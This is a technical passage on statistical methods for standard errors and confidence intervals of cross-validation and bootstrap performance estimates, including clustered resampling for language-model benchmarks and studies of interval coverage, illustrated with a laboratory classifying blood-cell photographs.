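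### Correcting the spread over repeated splits

Dividing the standard deviation S of the scores from J random splits by √J treats those scores as independent, although they all come from the same photographs. In 1999, Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that needs no extra model fits:

standard error = S × √( 1/J + n_test/n_train ).

To derive it, suppose that each score has variance v and that any two have correlation ρ. The average of the J scores then has variance

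v × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/J ].

The observed S² has an expected value of only v(1 − ρ), since whatever the scores have in common does not appear in the differences between them. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor that turns S² into an unbiased estimate:

1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

ρ cannot be determined from the data, so Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with the value it would have if the loss on a test example did not depend on which training examples the model had seen. Under that assumption, each score is the mean of n_test losses from a fixed set of n. If one loss has variance σ², a score has variance σ²/n_test. Two random test sets share n_test²/n examples on average, so the covariance of their scores is σ²/n. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ = n_test/n, so ρ/(1 − ρ) = n_test/n_train.

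Suppose the laboratory makes 15 splits of 80/20 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.020. The uncorrected standard error is 0.020/√15 = 0.0052. The corrected one is

0.020 × √(1/15 + 200/800) = 0.0113,

more than twice as large. With unlimited splits it would fall only to 0.010. For a 95% interval, Nadeau and Bengio multiply by a value from Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, here 2.14, which gives ±0.024.

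The standard error is proportional to the spread of the 15 scores, so it has the same relative error, about 19%. If the accuracy is 80% and the correction's assumption holds, the spread should average 0.025 and the standard error should be 0.014. A laboratory that observes a spread of 0.020 will then compute a standard error that is 20% too small. Pooling 1,000 losses avoids most of this noise.

### When the assumed correlation is wrong

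The correction assumes that scores from different splits are correlated only because their test sets overlap. In fact the splits also share training data, and an example can be in the test set of one split and the training set of another. O'Connell and Speiser worked out the effect when interactions between examples are small. With a share p of the data in each training set, the corrected variance differs from the true variance by

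−[ (2p − 1)V_train + 2pC ] / (p²n).

For 80/20 splits, the shortfall is (0.94V_train + 2.5C)/n. The correction is therefore too small when the choice of training examples matters and C is zero or positive, and too large when C is sufficiently negative. It is exact when V_train and C are both zero, but then the pooled losses also give the right answer for balanced k-fold cross-validation.

If models make different mistakes from one split to the next, the corrected standard error is instead too large. Suppose the losses of two models on the same photograph have a correlation of 0.3, and nothing else links the splits. The correlation between scores is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, below the assumed 0.2. In the example with 15 splits, the correct standard error would be 0.0072, so the corrected value of 0.0113 would be more than 50% too large.

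Nadeau and Bengio note that the correction adds no computation to ordinary k-fold cross-validation, but its derivation assumes independent random splits. In a k-fold run, the test folds never overlap. If losses do not depend on the training examples, the fold scores are independent, and dividing their standard deviation by √K is already correct. Applying the correction to ten folds multiplies the variance estimate by 2.1. With a fold spread of 0.040, it would raise the standard error from 0.0126 to 0.0184. This increase may compensate for refitting variance, but the derivation gives no reason to expect it to be the right amount.

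### The conservative alternative

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a method that avoids guessing the correlation. They designed it to overestimate the variance, because the tests in common use underestimated it.

1. Split the 1,000 photographs at random into two halves of 500.
2. Within each half, run the same repeated-split procedure with 200 test photographs per split, which leaves 300 for training.
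3. Take half the squared difference between the two average scores.
4. Repeat with M new random halvings, average the results and take the square root.

The halves share no photographs, so their scores are independent, and half the squared difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a study with 500 photographs. A study with 1,000 should have a smaller variance. Nadeau and Bengio proved that more test data cannot increase the variance, but only conjectured that more training data usually reduces it, so the method is conservative only for learners that satisfy the conjecture.

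If accuracy were 80% and the mistakes did not depend on the training examples, the method would give a standard error of about 0.019, compared with a true value of 0.014. Using 15 splits and ten halvings takes 300 model fits, in addition to the 15 for the score. Nadeau and Bengio found that five to ten halvings were enough and that using more than 15 splits helped little.

In their simulations, they drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each from 20,000 records of printed letters, then tested hypotheses about the error of a decision tree at the 10% level. Tests that used the uncorrected spread over splits, or the losses from a single split, rejected true hypotheses too often. With 90% of the data used for training, both new methods rejected true hypotheses about 10% of the time or slightly less. The assumed correlation therefore worked reasonably well in this case, even though a decision tree's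 losses do depend on its training examples. But the simulations covered only one dataset and two learners, the decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Replacing one example at a time

Austern and Zhou estimate the variance around the expected risk directly, including V_train and C. Their central limit theorem for this target requires that the learner's output not depend on the order of its training data. It also requires that replacing one training example change the model's risk by at most order 1/n, and that this change depend very little on the other examples.

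Their simulations show that C can have either sign. If C were zero, two-fold cross-validation would have half the variance of a single 50/50 split. For ridge regression with 1,000 examples, the variance was smaller by a factor of 3.4, so C was negative. For linear discriminant analysis in large samples, C was positive on one data source, where the factor was 1.6, and negative on the other, where it was 2.4.

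To measure the combined effect of an example's two roles, they exchange it for another and rerun the whole procedure:

1. Set aside half of the data as replacements, and run K-fold cross-validation on the other half.
2. Replace the first example in the working half with one from the reserve, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the cross-validation.
3. Record the change in the score, restore the original example, and do the same for every other example in the working half.

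Write Dᵢ for the change in the score when example i is replaced. The formula in the 2020 paper is

Ŝ² = (n/2) × (sum of all n/2 values of Dᵢ²),

with a standard error of Ŝ/√n. This is too large by a factor of √2, because each Dᵢ is the difference between two independent examples and so contains the variance of both. The multiplier should be n/4.

A fixed classifier makes this easy to check. If it is right on 80% of photographs, replacing one photograph with another has a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Each change moves the score on 500 photographs by 1/500, so the squared changes sum to 500 × 0.32/500² = 0.00064 on average. Multiplying by n/2 = 500 gives 0.32, twice the true loss variance of 0.16. Multiplying by n/4 instead gives 0.16, and the standard error for 1,000 photographs is then the usual √(0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.0126.

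Austern and Zhou tested the estimator on ridge regression, where a closed formula replaces the repeated fitting. Nominal 95% intervals contained the expected risk 92.9% of the time with 20 examples and 94.6% to 95.5% of the time with 40 to 800. Intervals √2 times too wide would have contained it about 99% of the time, so the simulation presumably used the correct scale.

For most other learners, the method requires too much computation. With ten folds and 1,000 photographs, there are 500 replacements, and each requires retraining nine of the ten models, or about 4,500 fits in total. Austern and Zhou call the estimator computationally intractable for large samples and general learners. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), it is unclear how to estimate this variance consistently without some examples from outside the dataset. The number of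 these spare examples must grow without limit as the dataset grows, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly, so far fewer than n/2 can be enough. If the laboratory kept 30 spare photographs and made 30 replacements, it would need about 280 fits. For the fixed classifier, the resulting standard error would be accurate to within about 13%.

Neural networks also cause a problem because, although a replacement should change the score by about 1/n, Jordan found that changing even one bit of the starting weights can eventually alter a network as much as a new seed does. Suppose changing a training photograph has the same effect, and reseeding alone gives the ten-fold score on 500 photographs a standard deviation of 0.003. Algorithm noise would then make up most of the squared changes, and the estimated standard error would be about 0.049 instead of 0.0126. Fixing the seed does not help if training amplifies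 small changes in the data. Such a learner violates the stability condition, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues aim to estimate the risk of the model trained on all the data. This target is surprising because they also prove that in ordinary linear regression, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation score contains no information about whether that particular fit turned out better or worse than usual. Cross-validating a second dataset with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes would estimate the first model's risk just as well.

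They also studied the case where the number of normally distributed input features grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. The variance of the fitted model's risk is then of order 1/n. Almost all of it comes from the outcomes, and the inputs contribute only a part of order 1/n². The correlation between the cross-validation score and the fitted model's risk goes to zero. If the number of features stays fixed as n grows, it stops mattering which risk cross-validation is taken to estimate. In simulations of logistic regression, the score tracked the fitted model's risk only weakly, with or without regularisation.

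A valid interval for the fitted model's risk is still possible, but it has to be wider. Bates and colleagues chose this target because they found a way to estimate the squared error around it, and they knew of no similar estimate for the expected risk. Their method compares a cross-validation score with the result on photographs that played no part in it. If the "inner" score comes from 900 photographs, and the "outer" score comes from testing a model trained on those 900 on the remaining 100, then

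E[(inner − risk)²] = E[(inner − outer)²] − E[(outer − risk)²],

where "risk" is the true risk of the model trained on the 900. This works because the outer score equals the risk plus test noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the inner score. Both terms on the right can be estimated from the data. The procedure for ten folds is:

1. Set aside one fold of 100 photographs.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 900 to get the inner score.
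3. Train a model on all 900 and test it on the 100 to get the outer score.
4. Record the squared difference between the two scores, and the variance of the 100 outer losses divided by 100.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many reshuffles, then subtract the average of the second quantity from the average of the first.

The result estimates the mean squared error of nine-fold cross-validation on 900 photographs, and Bates and colleagues multiply it by 9/10 to adjust for the full 1,000. Suppose the squared differences average 0.0019 and the test-noise terms average 0.0016. The estimated mean squared error is the difference, 0.0003, or 0.00027 after rescaling. Its square root, 0.0164, is the standard error. Calculating the standard error from the pooled losses would give 0.0126. The procedure also compares models trained on 800 and 900 photographs to estimate the bias from smaller training sets,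 and subtracts that estimate from the cross-validation score.

Bates and colleagues used 200 reshuffles. Their algorithm, as written, requires 90 inner fits and ten outer fits per reshuffle, or 20,000 in total. If training has no random elements, inner models that leave out the same two folds are identical, so reusing them would reduce the total to 11,000. The method needs many reshuffles because it subtracts one number from another of similar size. In the example, if the ten squared differences from one shuffle were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.0008, nearly three times the quantity the laboratory wants to estimate.

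### The coverage experiments

Bates and colleagues compared 90% intervals from nested cross-validation with 90% intervals from the pooled losses, which they call naive. The table shows how often each type of interval contained the risk of the model trained on all the data. The sparse models use a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and only four of their inputs affect the outcome.

| Learner and data | Pooled losses | Nested | Nested width relative to pooled |
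|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 examples, 20 inputs, lowest possible error 33% | 82% | 92% | 1.23 |
| The same, lowest possible error 23% | 86% | 95% | 1.47 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 90 examples, 1,000 inputs | 72% | 87% | 1.53 |
| The same, 200 examples | 79% | 92% | 1.66 |
| The same, 90 examples, correlated inputs | 70% | 87% | 1.80 |
| Sparse linear regression, 50 examples, 500 inputs | 78% | 88% | 1.27 |
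| The same, 100 examples | 73% | 95% | 1.89 |

In a sparse logistic regression with 90 examples, the pooled variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. For ordinary linear regression with 20 inputs, the pooled intervals had poor coverage with fewer than about 400 examples.

These failures are compatible with the good results that Bayle and colleagues report for the same formula. Their samples had at least 700 examples, their learners were stable, and they checked coverage of the average risk of the fold models. In the experiments in the table, Bates and colleagues used at most 200 examples, often with many more inputs than examples. Stability may fail in such conditions, and Bates and colleagues say it is unclear how the large-sample theorems relate to their small samples.

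The nested intervals are designed to cover the fitted model's risk, but in most of these settings they covered the expected risk about as well. For sparse logistic regression with 90 examples and uncorrelated inputs, coverage was 86% for the expected risk and 87% for the fitted model's risk. With correlated inputs, the figures were 84% and 87%, and for sparse linear regression with 50 examples they were 94% and 88%. A laboratory interested in the learning procedure could therefore use the intervals as an approximation, though no theorem justifies this use.

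No theorem guarantees the coverage for the fitted model's risk either. Bates and colleagues prove that their estimate of the mean squared error is unbiased for the slightly smaller study, but an unbiased estimate can still be noisy, and the interval also assumes approximate normality. The estimate is a difference and can be negative, so they keep the standard error between the pooled value and √K times that value, here between 0.0126 and 0.040. These limits prevent absurd results but give up exact unbiasedness, and the lower limit prevents the method from correcting a pooled standard error that is too large. The main evidence for the method therefore comes from the simulations, where its coverage was closer to 90% than that of the pooled intervals in nearly every row of the table.

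Computing time is a more serious limitation for large models. If a neural network takes an hour to train, 20,000 fits would take more than two years on one machine. But the pooled intervals did worst on small datasets, and 20,000 fits of a penalised regression on 100 examples are feasible.

The table compares the methods on 1,000 photographs, with 80/20 splits for the two repeated-split methods and ten folds for the others. The fit counts include the fits needed to compute the score itself.

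| Method | Target | Model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled losses | Average risk of the ten fitted models | 10 |
| Corrected spread over 15 splits | Expected risk with 800 training examples | 15 |
| Conservative method, ten halvings | Expected risk with 800 training examples | 315 |
| Replace-one | Expected risk with 900 training examples | About 4,500 |
| Nested cross-validation, 200 reshuffles | Risk of the model trained on all 1,000 | 11,000 to 20,000 |

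## Computing a standard error with the bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the laboratory's data as a stand-in for the population, draws new datasets from them, and measures how much the score varies across those datasets. The test-set bootstrap takes seconds, but its standard error applies only to one finished model. The refitting bootstrap can also include the effect of the training data, but it can take thousands of fits.

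### Resampling the test results of one model

Suppose the laboratory trains a classifier on 500 of its photographs and tests it on the other 500, and the classifier gets 400 right. The laboratory draws 500 of the test losses with replacement, computes the score from them, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these scores is the standard error. For a 95% interval, the laboratory drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the scores and takes the range of the rest.

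Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, add the condition that the laboratory must not have used any of the resampled photographs to train the model or to choose its design and settings. If it has, the bootstrap will put a narrow interval around an inflated score.

For accuracy, the result matches the binomial standard error:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for any plain average over many test questions, because dividing the standard deviation of the losses by √n gives the same result. It is useful for scores that are not averages. *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark of language models on clinical genetics, uses 1,000 resamples for the true-positive rate, the true-negative rate and the F1 score, which combines three counts:

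F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

Suppose 50 of the 500 test photographs show abnormal cells, and the classifier finds 35 of them but also flags 25 healthy cells. Its F1 is 0.64, and the bootstrap standard error is about 0.054. Putting 0.64 into the binomial formula gives 0.021, which is far too small because F1 depends mostly on the few abnormal cells.

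The test-set bootstrap leaves out training noise, because the model never changes. Suppose that models trained on other samples of 500 photographs would have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.012. The standard deviation of the score over complete repetitions of the study is then

√(0.0179² + 0.012²) = 0.0215.

A nominal 95% interval that uses 0.0179 would contain the procedure's expected accuracy only about 90% of the time, no matter how many resamples the laboratory drew. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports the two kinds of noise separately. Its ± values are standard deviations across random seeds, and each training run also has a bootstrap interval over the test problems, computed from 5,000 resamples.

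The smaller figure is right for the company that sells a blood-cell instrument, because the company will install this particular classifier. When a large language model costs too much to train twice, the smaller figure is often the only one available. It then supports statements about how the model would do on similar questions, but not about whether its training method would work as well a second time.

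Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. A laboratory that collects several answers per question should average them within each question and then resample the questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one answer per question, each question's score has a variance of 1/4, and averaging four answers halves this to 1/8. If the laboratory instead resampled all the answers as though they were independent, its standard error would be 29% too small. Making the model always give its likelier answer would not help here, because it would remove the variation among answers to the same question but triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

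### Test items that come in groups

If the 500 test photographs come from 50 patients, ten from each, the laboratory should resample patients instead of single photographs: it draws 50 patients with replacement and includes all ten photographs each time it draws a patient. This is a cluster bootstrap. For groups of m items, where the losses on two items from the same group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance of the average by

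1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten photographs per patient and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the standard error rises from 0.0179 to 0.030.

Miller gives a formula that makes the same adjustment for averages, without resampling, and applies it to Anthropic models on three language benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics question in ten languages. The standard errors are in percentage points.

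| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's scores on two translations of the same question.

Groups also arise when an experiment tests the same item under several conditions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) resamples whole items because the results for one item share a recorded trajectory and a random seed.

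A cluster bootstrap works poorly with few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of a question from one template. The number of problems stayed the same while the number of templates fell. The last two columns show how often nominal 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool of problems.

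| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Interval ignoring templates | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that ignored templates stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout. Their coverage was 99% in the first row partly because the draws used up much of the pool of templates, which made the scores vary less than they would have with an unlimited supply.

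Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The cluster bootstrap interval contained the full-benchmark score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. When all the tasks come from one repository, every resample contains only that repository, so the interval has no width.

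Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and to multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten templates with ten variants each, this raised the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage returned to 93–98% on the grouped GSM-Symbolic sets, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. The adjustment worked less well for estimates of the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right, where coverage was as low as 76%.

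The groups to resample are those that would differ in another test set. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When Qiu took all the problems from only 12 combinations, choosing a new 12 each time, intervals that ignored the grouping had 58% coverage. When every draw kept the same mix of subjects and difficulties, coverage was 99%. A laboratory whose test sets always have the same mix should therefore keep that mix fixed when resampling, rather than resample the combinations.

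### Small test sets

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that confidence intervals based on the normal approximation are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The bootstrap does not fix this for accuracy, because it gives the same standard error as the binomial formula and can draw only from the results already collected.

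Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the test has 50 questions. The model has a 7.7% chance of getting them all right. If it does, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals and other alternatives to the normal approximation. For 50 right answers out of 50, a Bayesian calculation that treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test gives a 95% interval from 93.0% to just under 100%, which contains the true value.

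### The spread of out-of-bag scores

Suppose the laboratory returns to all 1,000 photographs and runs the refitting bootstrap with 50 samples, each leaving about 368 photographs for testing. Neither the standard deviation of the 50 scores nor that standard deviation divided by √50 is the standard error of their average.

A classifier that makes the same mistakes whatever its training data shows why. If it is right on 80% of the photographs, the test sets are random selections from the same 1,000 losses, so the scores have a standard deviation of

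√( (0.16/368) × (1 − 0.368) ) = 0.0166.

Dividing the spread of the 50 scores by √50 gives 0.0023, and this figure would go to zero with more refits. But the average depends on which 1,000 photographs the laboratory collected, and its real standard error is 0.0129. The result is far too small because dividing by √50 is valid only if the scores come from separate datasets. Without the division, the spread is somewhat too large because it describes the score from a single refit, which uses only about a third of the photographs for testing.

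### Changing the weight of each example

Efron and Tibshirani's 1997 paper on the .632+ rule also gave a standard error for the out-of-bag estimate that uses the refits the laboratory already has. It measures how much the estimate would change if one photograph were slightly more common in the population that the bootstrap draws from. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues set out the calculation, which for B bootstrap samples is:

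1. For each sample b, add up the losses on its out-of-bag photographs and divide by n. Call the result q_b.
2. For each photograph i, count its copies in each sample, N_ib, and average the counts over the samples to get N̄ᵢ. Also count the samples that leave it out, Bᵢ.
3. Combine these with Eᵢ, the average out-of-bag loss on photograph i, and the overall estimate E_oob:

   Dᵢ = (2 + 1/(n − 1)) × (Eᵢ − E_oob)/n + (1/Bᵢ) × Σ (N_ib − N̄ᵢ) q_b,

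   where the sum runs over all B samples.
4. The standard error is √(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²).

The last term in Dᵢ measures whether samples with more copies of photograph i give better or worse scores, so it includes the photograph's effect on training. It also includes an unwanted effect, because a system trained on a sample that contains photograph i cannot be tested on that photograph. The first term corrects for this and adds the photograph's own effect as a test item, so its multiplier is about 2 instead of 1.

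With unlimited bootstrap samples, the two terms combine to (eᵢ − ē)/n for the classifier that always makes the same mistakes, where eᵢ is the loss on photograph i and ē is the average loss. This gives the binomial standard error, 0.0126. If the training data affect the model, the standard error also includes noise from sampling the training data. For the .632+ estimate, the method multiplies the standard error by the ratio of the .632+ estimate to the out-of-bag estimate.

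This method needs far more bootstrap samples than computing the score does. Each Dᵢ includes random error because the number of bootstrap samples, B, is finite, and squaring makes the errors' contributions positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. For the same classifier, they add about 0.30/B to the sum of squares, whose correct value is 0.00016. With 50 samples, the standard error would be about 0.079, more than six times too large. With 10,000 samples, it would be 0.0138, still about 9% too large.

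Efron and Tibshirani also gave a version that corrects for this error. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues omitted the correction because it sometimes produced negative estimates when there were few bootstrap samples, and they expected it to matter little when there were many. In this example, the correction matters little only if there are several times as many bootstrap samples as photographs.

### Rerunning the whole evaluation

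A more general approach is to repeat the entire cross-validation on each bootstrap sample and measure the spread of the final scores. This works for scores such as AUC, and the spread includes the effect of drawing different training data. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with doing this directly.

A bootstrap sample contains duplicates, so a random split can put copies of the same photograph in both the training and test parts. In an example with 90 observations and a linear regression on ten inputs, the bootstrapped error estimates were on average 0.80 standard errors too low. Bootstrapping also takes a lot of computation. With 400 bootstrap samples and 200 random splits of each, the laboratory would have to train 80,000 models.

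Jiang and colleagues proposed a way to prevent the overlap in 2008. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues describe the method, bootstrap case cross-validation, as leave-one-out applied to each bootstrap sample:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample.
2. Remove every copy of one photograph, train on the rest, and record the loss on that photograph.
3. Do this for each distinct photograph, and average the losses, counting each one as often as its photograph appears in the sample.
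4. Repeat for R bootstrap samples, and use the percentiles of the R averages as the limits of the interval.

The models train on about 631 distinct photographs, so their errors are usually too high. An optional correction shifts the interval by the difference between the average of the bootstrapped scores and the ordinary leave-one-out score. The method takes about (0.632R + 1)n fits for R bootstrap samples and n photographs. With 1,000 bootstrap samples, that is 633,000 fits for 1,000 photographs and 63,300 for 100. The method is therefore practical only for small datasets and learners that train quickly.

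### Intervals for bootstrap-corrected scores

Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*, address the common practice in medicine of fitting a regression to all the patients, measuring its performance on the same patients, and subtracting an estimate of the resulting optimism. Most papers then report a confidence interval that ignores this correction.

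Their simpler method is the location-shifted bootstrap:

1. Fit the model to each bootstrap sample and score it on that same sample.
2. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores.
3. Move both ends of the range by the estimated optimism.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 on its own training patients, a corrected AUC of 0.80, and a bootstrap range of 0.81 to 0.89. Subtracting the estimated optimism, 0.05, from both ends of the range gives a shifted interval of 0.76 to 0.84. This takes little extra work, since estimating the optimism already required the refits. Noma and colleagues warn that the interval can be too narrow, because the estimate of the optimism also varies from one dataset to another.

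The problem is much worse for a learner that memorises its training data. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier scores 100% on every bootstrap sample it trains on, so the shifted interval is a single point. The method suits the regression models it was designed for, but not a typical neural network.

The two-stage bootstrap accounts for the variation in the correction. It draws many bootstrap samples and calculates a corrected score for each by drawing further bootstrap samples from it. The percentiles of the corrected scores give the interval. With 2,000 samples at each stage, this takes 4 million fits, or about 11 hours at a hundredth of a second per fit. In simulations by Noma and colleagues, these intervals were generally wider than the uncorrected ones and had better coverage.

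Duplicates can also cause problems if the correction uses out-of-bag scores, as .632 and .632+ do. An outer sample may contain two copies of a patient, and the inner draw may select one and leave the other for testing. If the program treats copies as separate patients, about 47% of the inner out-of-bag tests will be on a patient who is also in the training data. Testing only on patients with no copy in the inner sample prevents this.

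### Separating sampling variance from split noise

Cai and colleagues designed a faster bootstrap for scores that average over many random splits. They target the expected risk of a system trained on as many examples as each split uses for training.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, and record how many times it contains each of the n original examples. These counts are the weights.
2. Divide the original examples, not the copies, into a training and a test part, then apply the weights. Copies of an example therefore always stay together.
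3. Train on the weighted training part and score the model on the weighted test part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for J different splits, with J around 10 to 20.
5. Repeat everything for about 400 bootstrap samples.

The weighted training part has fewer distinct examples than an ordinary training set, so Cai and colleagues make it somewhat larger. In one application, they used 12 folds for the bootstrap and 10 for the score itself.

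To keep J small, they fit a random-effects model, which divides each score into separate random parts:

score = overall mean + effect of the bootstrap sample + effect of the split.

The variance of the bootstrap-sample effect estimates the sampling variance, the part that comes from the data. It is calculated as

(variance of the bootstrap samples' average scores) − (variance between splits of the same sample)/J.

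Suppose the laboratory uses 20 splits per sample, the averages have a variance of 0.00025, and the splits within a sample have a variance of 0.0016. The sampling variance is 0.00025 − 0.0016/20 = 0.00017, and the standard error is 0.0130. Without the subtraction, the standard error would be 0.0158. This takes 400 × 20 = 8,000 fits instead of 80,000. For a fixed number of fits, the best number of splits per sample, J, is roughly the variance between splits divided by the sampling variance. That ratio was about 20 in Cai and colleagues' linear regression example, and it would be about 9 here.

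The subtraction removes all the split noise, which is appropriate when the reported score averages over hundreds of splits. O'Connell and Speiser point out that the result is too small when the score comes from only a few splits. If the laboratory reported the average of ten random splits, it would have to add about 0.0016/10 back to the variance, which would raise the standard error to 0.018.

### Coverage with many and few bootstrap samples

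Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, each with 90 examples. They used linear regression scored by mean absolute error and logistic regression scored by AUC. Each learner had either 10 or 1,000 inputs. With 1,000, it used a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero.

They also tried a size adjustment. A bootstrap training set has fewer distinct examples than a real one, which can make the variance estimate too large, so the adjustment multiplies it by

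1 − 0.368 × (training share of the data).

When 80% of the data is used for training, this makes the standard error 16% smaller. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the expected performance of models trained on 80 examples.

| Learner | 400 samples, unadjusted | 400 samples, adjusted | 20 samples, adjusted | 20 samples, adjusted and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 inputs | 97.7% | 93.3% | 89.8% | 98.4% |
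| Linear with lasso, 1,000 inputs | 99.4% | 97.9% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Logistic, 10 inputs | 94.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 97.5% |
| Logistic with lasso, 1,000 inputs | 98.8% | 94.8% | 92.8% | 96.7% |

With 1,000 datasets, these percentages are accurate to within about one or two points. The adjustment helped three of the learners, whose unadjusted intervals were too wide, but it made the intervals for ordinary logistic regression too narrow. An interval that is too narrow is usually a more serious error than one that is too wide, which favours the unadjusted version when the laboratory can't check coverage by simulation.

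The last two columns use only 20 bootstrap samples, so the estimated standard error is very noisy. To allow for this, Cai and colleagues add a calibration step. They resample the 20 groups of scores many times, recalculate the sampling variance each time, and use how much it varies to choose a multiplier larger than 1.96. This step needs no more model fits. For linear regression, the whole procedure took 500 fits, with 25 splits for each of the 20 samples. Calibration restored the coverage but widened the typical interval by 10% to 40%, depending on the learner and training size.

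The subtraction also becomes unreliable with so few samples. For AUC with ten inputs, 25 splits per sample often gave an estimated sampling variance of zero when the training sets were large, so Cai and colleagues used 50.

In a linear-regression comparison with the bootstrap, nested cross-validation's 95% intervals contained the expected risk 91.8% of the time with ten inputs and 91.2% with 1,000. The bootstrap was more conservative. It can also be used for AUC, which nested cross-validation does not directly handle because AUC is not an average of separate losses.

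### When refitting on resampled data fails

Keeping copies of an example together prevents overlap between training and test data, but the copies can still distort the variance. O'Connell and Speiser note that the method works only if giving an example more weight in training changes the model as fresh examples would. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier fails this condition because it ignores second copies. For this classifier, the bootstrap estimates the test part of the variance correctly, but the parts that involve training come out at about 58% of their true size, the same shortfall as in the spread across bootstrap refits.

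Unstable learners cause a different problem. The large-sample argument of Cai and colleagues requires that the fitted model behave approximately like an average of small contributions from individual examples, and that the performance measure change smoothly with the model. The lasso breaks the first requirement, since a small change in the data can move a coefficient to or from exactly zero. The simulated intervals for the lasso were still wide enough in most settings. But Cai and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance to save computing time, so the simulations did not test a procedure that tunes its settings on each resample.

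Seed noise is less of a problem for this bootstrap than for the method that replaces one example at a time, where it can hide the effect of a single photograph. With 1,000 photographs, a bootstrap sample typically changes the score by about 0.013, which is much easier to detect. If each fit uses a new seed, this noise also varies between fits on the same bootstrap sample, so the random-effects calculation subtracts it along with the split noise.

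O'Connell and Speiser suggest avoiding duplicates by estimating the population, simulating complete new datasets from it, and repeating the evaluation with the original splits. This reproduces every part of the variance, including the split noise of a short run, as long as the simulated data are realistic. Realistic simulation is feasible for a table with a few well-understood measurements per patient, but much harder for photographs of blood cells.

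## How often the intervals contain the true error

Few of these intervals have been proved to contain the trained model's risk, or the expected risk, at the stated rate, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental. A laboratory can't check its own interval because it doesn't know the true error, but researchers can test a method on a data source large enough that they know the true error almost exactly.

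### Measuring coverage

1. Draw a dataset from the source, say 1,000 photographs, and compute the interval from those alone.
2. Train a model on all 1,000 and test it on a separate validation set of 100,000. Its average loss there is very close to its risk.
3. Repeat this with 500 fresh datasets. The average of the 500 risks estimates the expected risk.
4. Count how many of the 500 intervals contain each target.

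At 80% accuracy, a score from the validation set of 100,000 photographs has a standard error of √(0.16/100,000) = 0.0013, a tenth of the standard error of a score from 1,000 photographs. If a method's true coverage is 95%, an estimate of that coverage from 500 repetitions has a standard error of about one percentage point.

Coverage alone is not enough to rank the methods, since an interval from 0% to 100% accuracy always contains the true value. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues therefore also measured width, dividing each method's median width by the standard deviation of its score across the repeated datasets. For a well-calibrated 95% interval, this ratio should be 2 × 1.96, or about 4. The number of model fits matters too, because some methods need thousands to match what others achieve with 25.

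### Thirteen methods on nineteen data sources

Their benchmark compared 13 methods on 19 sources of tabular data, with datasets of 100 to 10,000 examples, and took about 136 years of processor time. One source was a physics simulation of particle collisions. Eight came from formulas, and three used correlations estimated from medical data. For the other seven, the researchers trained a small language model on the rows of real tables and had it generate millions of new rows.

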